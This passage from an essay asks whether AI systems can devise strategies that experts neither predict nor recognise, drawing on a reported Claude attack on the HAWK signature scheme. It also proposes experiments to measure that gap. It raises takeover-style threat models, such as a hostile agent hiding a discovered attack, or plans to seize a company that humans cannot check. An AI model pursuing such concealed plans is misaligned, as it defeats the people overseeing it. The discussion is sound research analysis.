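Cryptography is closer to a contest, because its designers try to anticipate every possible attack. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found an attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures that could resist quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

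The attack effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each additional bit doubles the attacker's work. Halving a strength of 128 bits to 64 would therefore divide the work by 2⁶⁴, or about 18 quintillion.

The reviewers were looking for weaknesses in HAWK, so they knew it might have one, but apparently none of them had thought of this one. The designers recognised it almost at once, so it was unconceived. The review also left time to respond, because nobody had yet deployed HAWK. But the designers learned of the attack only because Anthropic published it. A hostile agent would have kept it secret and waited for people to start using the scheme, and experts' ability to recognise a strategy quickly matters much less if nobody shows it to them.

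### What games and proofs cannot test

In almost all these cases, people had not predicted or conceived of the strategy but could still recognise it, partly because they can check the results of games and proofs without judging the plan. In Go, anyone can see who won. In mathematics, Lean can verify a proof even if no human can judge its ideas. Aaronson noted in November that no AI result with a Lean certificate had yet needed to be retracted, although several without one had.

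When a proof checker such as Lean confirms a proof, people may not notice that experts would have failed to recognize it as correct. According to Moshkovitz, OpenAI's Unique Games paper had irrelevant citations, a strange construction and no explanation of how it avoided known obstacles. If it had come from an unknown author and without a certificate, an expert might reasonably have thrown it away, as the tenth-century householder would have thrown away the plan for an air conditioner. No equivalent of Lean exists for a plan to win an election or take over a company, so people must judge such plans for themselves or wait to see what happens.

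Fixed rules also limit the facts an agent can use. Every fact needed for a proof follows from axioms that mathematicians already have, but an agent in the physical world can use facts that only it has discovered. Others could not deduce those facts however long they studied its plan.

The selection of problems and results also biases the record. Humans chose the problems, so each question was one that humans could already ask. Fortnow (2026) notes in *Open No More* that OpenAI's system solved fewer than 10% of the problems it received, so the famous successes overstate how often AI outdoes experts. The record may also understate what AI can find, because it may leave out ideas that people could not make sense of. Companies are more likely to publish results that they can check or explain, and researchers such as Schut and colleagues deliberately look for ideas they can teach.

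These discoveries also don't measure the size of any cognitive gap. Ten thousand agents working for days may find what one agent of the same ability would miss. Claude's success with HAWK doesn't show whether it was modestly smarter than the reviewers, much smarter, or just more persistent. The cases are therefore evidence about whether AI can surprise experts, but they provide little evidence about premise 4 of the chimpanzee argument, which is about what a small improvement in a mind would do.

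### A test in an open domain

A better test would use tasks without fixed rules, such as running a business or designing a physical experiment. Experts would first list every strategy they could think of and estimate how likely each was to succeed. An AI system would then produce a plan, and a second group of experts would judge whether the plan would work before anyone tried it.

These experts would also need to see plans that fail, because otherwise they could score perfectly by approving everything. Suppose they judge 100 plans, half of which work. If they get about 50 right, they can't tell good plans from bad ones, and they can't recognise many of the plans that work. If they get 90 right, they can recognise most of the plans that work. The researchers would have to include every plan the AI system produced, not only those it could explain well.

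After the outcome, the researchers could reveal the facts behind a plan one at a time. If the experts then understood it, they had lacked only knowledge. The researchers could test that understanding by changing one part of the plan and asking the experts what would happen. They could also include plans from human specialists in unrelated fields for comparison, since an expert may be just as baffled by a plan from a human chemist as by one from a machine.

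To study small gaps, researchers could use AI models as the observers too. An older model could try to predict and judge the plans of a slightly newer one, then of one newer still. If the share of plans it failed to recognise rose steadily with the gap, that would suggest a gradient. If it did well up to a certain gap and then failed on nearly every plan, that would suggest a threshold. Models trained on different data would differ in knowledge as well as ability, so the researchers would have to give all the models the same facts.

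The main difficulty is safety, because testing an unrecognisable plan means carrying it out without being confident of what it will do. Researchers could test it in a simulation or a closed laboratory, but a simulation contains only the possibilities its designers thought of, and a closed laboratory removes many of the opportunities that make an open domain worth testing.
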